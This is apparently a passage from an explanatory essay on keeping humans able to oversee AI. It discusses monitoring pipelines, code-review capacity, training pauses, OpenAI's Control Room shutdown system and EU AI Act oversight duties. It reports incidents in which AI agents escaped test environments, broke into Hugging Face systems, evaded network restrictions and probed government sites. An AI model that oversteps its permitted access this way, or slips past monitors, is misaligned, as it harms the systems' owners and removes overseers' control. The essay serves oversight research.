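Developers also test finished and half-finished models, often using another model to score the results. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, Anthropic went back over more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs in July and August 2026 and disclosed three incidents in which its models had got out of the test environment. At an assumed fifteen minutes a run, one person would need about 21 years to read them all. If each incident involved a single run, a random sample of 300 would have had less than a 1 percent chance of including any of them. Human review is hardly a practical way to find incidents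 this rare unless software first narrows down the runs.

Code review is the job people could most plausibly take back. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it is merged into the shared version.

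By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The table applies the study's percentages to every 100 pull requests at the start, so the figures are approximate.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
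| Reviewed by AI | 19 | 260 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People were reviewing more than twice as many changes as before, but nine times as many changes had no human reviewer. Restoring the old coverage of 89 percent would require people to review about 276 changes instead of 211, or roughly 30 percent more. Each active developer submitted about 44 pull requests in April 2026, of which about 14 would have had no human reviewer. Reading those at half an hour each would take seven hours per developer per month, which is a lot of time but feasible. Restoring the old share of reviews with written comments would be harder, because the number of such reviews would have to nearly double.

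Monitoring agents is at the other extreme. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a multi-stage monitoring system. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and available reasoning. People see only the final alerts. OpenAI estimates that the system uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

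People could not read everything the detectors check. An agent that produces 50 tokens a second writes about 2,250 words a minute, and a person reads perhaps 250. Keeping up with one agent would take nine people, each reading a different part of its output without stopping to think, and a developer may run thousands of agents at once.

### Less time, and harder work to judge

The Massachusetts scoring fault did little lasting harm because the state had weeks to correct it before families received full reports. An AI agent, however, can delete files, make a payment or publish private data before anyone has opened the alert. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, notes that some of an agent's actions may be impossible to undo and questions whether emergency off-switches will always work.

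OpenAI's process can take an hour even when it runs as planned. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. At the speed assumed above, one agent would produce about 135,000 words in that hour, more than most novels.

Asking a person to approve each step in advance would prevent some of this harm, but users who approve one request after another stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe this as "approval fatigue" in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Users also have a reason to click yes because they are trying to get their own work done.

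Human reviewers might be unable to judge some work even with unlimited time. A caseworker with all the payslips can eventually recalculate a debt, but someone who doesn't understand a security patch may be no nearer to judging it after a week. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people fell back on shortcuts, such as treating fluent prose or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced developers assumed that code was correct because it had passed its tests.

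One option is to give the reviewer an AI assistant. Bowman and colleagues tried this in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). People answered difficult multiple-choice questions while talking to a chatbot that was often wrong, and they did substantially better than either the chatbot alone or people without it. The researchers already had the correct answers, so they could check whether the chatbot had helped.

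That was an encouraging start, but the chatbot was far weaker than current models. Vaccaro and colleagues found that when a machine outperforms people at a task, people working with it often do worse than the machine alone. Assisted review also makes a poor fallback, because if people can judge a piece of work only with an assistant's help, an institution that stops trusting the assistant can't rely on its human reviewers either.

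More recent evidence comes from scientific peer review, where the work is hard even for specialists. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8 percent were correct. AI can evidently direct an expert to real problems that other experts missed. But nearly one in five of these points was wrong, and it took specialists to identify the errors, which a reader from outside the field might have accepted.

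The same difficulty affects a survey in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), which covers a trial of AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference. About 54 percent of respondents found the AI reviews useful, but 49 percent thought the AI had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught. Only 14 percent said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. These opinions don't establish whether the people who kept their original view were right to do so.

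Reviewers need help that leaves them better able to judge for themselves. Buçinca and colleagues tested contrastive explanations that did this, but only for choices between exercises, not for work well beyond a person's own ability.

### When the checker itself is in doubt

If people can't take over, a developer can replace a distrusted checker with another automated one. The replacement works at the same speed, so no backlog forms. It helps more if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each checker misses 20 of every 100 errors, using both leaves 4 unnoticed when their mistakes are unrelated, but 20 when they miss the same errors.

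Two models may well share blind spots. In the study of scientific papers, pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 percent of the time. A human and an AI did so 5.1 percent of the time, and two humans 3.4 percent. OpRaise reports a similar pattern when language models marked essays. Neither result measures how often two models miss the same error, since reviewers can also agree when both are right. Still, a second model is a better remedy for an outage or bug in the first than for a weakness both may have because of similar training.

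A human reviewer offers a more distinct view than another model does, but works too slowly to check everything. The obvious compromise is to have two dissimilar models check all the work and have people review a random sample plus the cases where the models disagree. The random sample can catch errors that both models miss, which would not show up as disagreements.

### Stopping instead of reviewing

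Another option is to stop the work, and OpenAI has relied heavily on it. In July 2026 its agents broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

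Stopping jobs avoids the need to find thousands of reviewers at once, but it left OpenAI with a backlog, which the company worked through one job at a time to decide what could safely resume. In mid-August, many jobs involving its Astra models were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and its largest planned training run was on hold. The company put safety and alignment research at the front of the queue, which means the halt had interrupted some of the research meant to make the models safer.

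OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent in training got past its network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot service. According to 吴 (2026), *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, a report for China's state broadcaster, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes. The human team stepped in 3 minutes later and ended the training run 2.5 hours after that.

OpenAI's *Control Room* has since described a faster way to carry out such a decision, using a central system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of the decision. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how the system works. The monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identity. When the job next requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and blocks the request if it does not. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs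 because stored permissions take time to update.

A faster switch would have saved very little of the 2.5 hours in September if staff spent most of that time deciding what to do, but nearly all of it if they decided quickly and then struggled to shut the job down.

OpenAI has also automated some of these decisions. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on 18 November, sets out safeguards from training through to public release. Training runs have no internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An automatic stop is sensible for an event that should never happen, because a false alarm wastes only some training time, but it would work badly for an ambiguous event that occurs hundreds of times a day.

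Model output also stops if Control Room itself fails. This prevents jobs from running unsupervised, but one fault could halt all of OpenAI's most advanced research.

The published accounts show only part of the cost of stopping. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. 北京商报 reported that the company would abandon the training run involved in the September incident and start a new one, so it lost at least some of the computing time already spent. ChatGPT and the company's other public services kept running. Halting them would pass much of the cost on to customers, some of whom may no longer have staff who can do the work.

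Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again. The September pause ended on 1 October. A company that pauses repeatedly bears these costs each time, while its competitors may carry on.

Anthropic argued in August that it had less need to pause because its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But 北京商报 reported that after the incidents in its own tests, Anthropic froze the settings of some training environments, paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work. Its guardrails evidently did not remove the need for a partial halt, and reassigning the engineers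 took them away from other work.

A developer can also plan for the delay from the start. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in other safety-critical industries, though OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal to work towards. Scheduled stops let a few experts examine the evidence when there is no emergency, but they do nothing about a problem that appears and causes harm between stops.

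### Keeping people able to check

Each of these designs still depends on someone who can tell whether the alarm was false or whether a job can safely restart. Mitchell and colleagues list ways to keep people able to do this. Reviewers would regularly do the underlying task without AI, record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks. Organisations would plant known errors in an agent's output and give reviewers who miss them a rest or more training.

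Most of this is good advice, and it resembles the reserve of skill that Gan and Gan recommend, but it uses up review capacity. The agency in the earlier example had so little slack that a backlog would start to form if its reviewers spent a tenth of their time on practice and breaks, even with the machine working. An organisation that adopts these measures without hiring more reviewers or sending them fewer cases may bring back the overload that made its reviewers careless.

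Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how reviewers behave. Reviewers may no longer be checking properly if their review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or if they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this tracking is workplace surveillance and that people may change their behaviour to suit it. For example, a reviewer who knows she is being timed can leave a file open without reading it. Planted errors are harder to game because reviewers have to find them.

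Outside assessors can supply a judgement that doesn't depend on the company's staff. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November 2026, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine the company's safeguards, monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. The pilot's protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and the period before publication. Assessors like these could discover that a monitor is unreliable, but they could not take over its work. They are closer to the insurer's inspectors in Bauer's model than to a reserve of reviewers.

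### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including many that mark students or decide who receives public benefits. Gan and Gan summarise the two main provisions. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by staying aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

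According to Mitchell and colleagues, the Act requires overseers to be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, intervene in its operation, and disregard, override or reverse what it produces. These skills are demanding, and an overseer who can stop the system but can't tell when to do so would meet only part of the requirement.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on their type. This gives organisations time to prepare, but it helps only if they use that time to train people. If they automate more of the work instead, they may have fewer competent overseers when the duties begin than they have now.

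As Gan and Gan point out, the Act does not specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they could manage while an automated part of the system is unavailable. An agency could appoint an experienced caseworker in 2027, give her a training course, and have her approve the machine's decisions for five years. The two articles, as Gan and Gan describe them, would not require her to decide a case unaided in that time. The rules for American reactor operators do require regular practice.

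The European Data Protection Supervisor's 2025 guide warns against several mistaken assumptions about human oversight. It cites a study of radiologists that gives good reason not to assume that an experienced person will catch the machine's errors. A regulator who checks only an overseer's qualifications would be making that assumption.

Much of the oversight inside AI companies falls outside these duties. A model that grades answers in a training run would not normally count as a high-risk system, although its mistakes can end up in a product that millions of people use.

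### Do agents wear down the people who oversee them?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say an agent produces more than a person can follow, so the person starts to approve its plans without really examining them. The rest of their argument applies Bainbridge's to agents: the person loses practice and track of events, and so can't step in when something unusual happens.

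The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training will reward that kind of output, which then makes careful review less likely. This can happen without the developer intending it, whenever approval counts as success and nobody separately checks whether the approved work was any good.

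This is a position paper with no measurements of its own. It draws on research on automation bias, interviews with developers, people's own reports of losing concentration, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Together, these make the argument plausible. But much of the evidence concerns people who used AI to do a task, not people who supervised it, and little of it follows the same people for long. The colonoscopy studies, which come closer to a direct test, conflict with each other.

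Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise partway through a multi-step plan. That is a real difference in workload, but it doesn't establish that the loss of skill would be permanent or that people wouldn't learn which steps deserve their attention.

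The software company provides some evidence that reducing human review did not cause a sudden collapse in quality. Its output per developer doubled and a smaller share of changes had a human reviewer, yet He and colleagues found no rise in the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change. Reversals per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, but the number of pull requests rose faster. After AI wrote a change, its author was also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

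Reversal rates would not necessarily reveal a slow decline, because somebody has to notice a bad change before anyone reverses it, and a hidden security flaw or badly organised code can go unnoticed for years. The researchers acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems. The company they studied was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

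The study doesn't show whether the reviewers became less able, because nobody tested them. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. That looks more like a shortage of time than a loss of ability, although the comments in 2026 may have been less perceptive than those in 2024. Changes written by AI also received about 9 percent more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20 percent longer to get from first human review to merging, so reviewers were apparently not just approving them without scrutiny.

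The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because He and colleagues measured how people and AI reviewers performed together, while Mitchell and colleagues are concerned with what the people could do by themselves. By the end of the study, AI was reviewing 84 percent of pull requests, so the AI reviewers may be partly responsible for the steady rate of reversals. If the company had to switch them off, its record up to April 2026 would be weak evidence of how well its staff would cope.

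A more direct test would be to plant errors in code and see whether reviewers who normally use AI had become worse at finding them without it than colleagues who still worked by hand. The company would have to hurry, or pay some people to go without AI, because only 36 developers in the study were still working by hand after a new model was released in February 2026.
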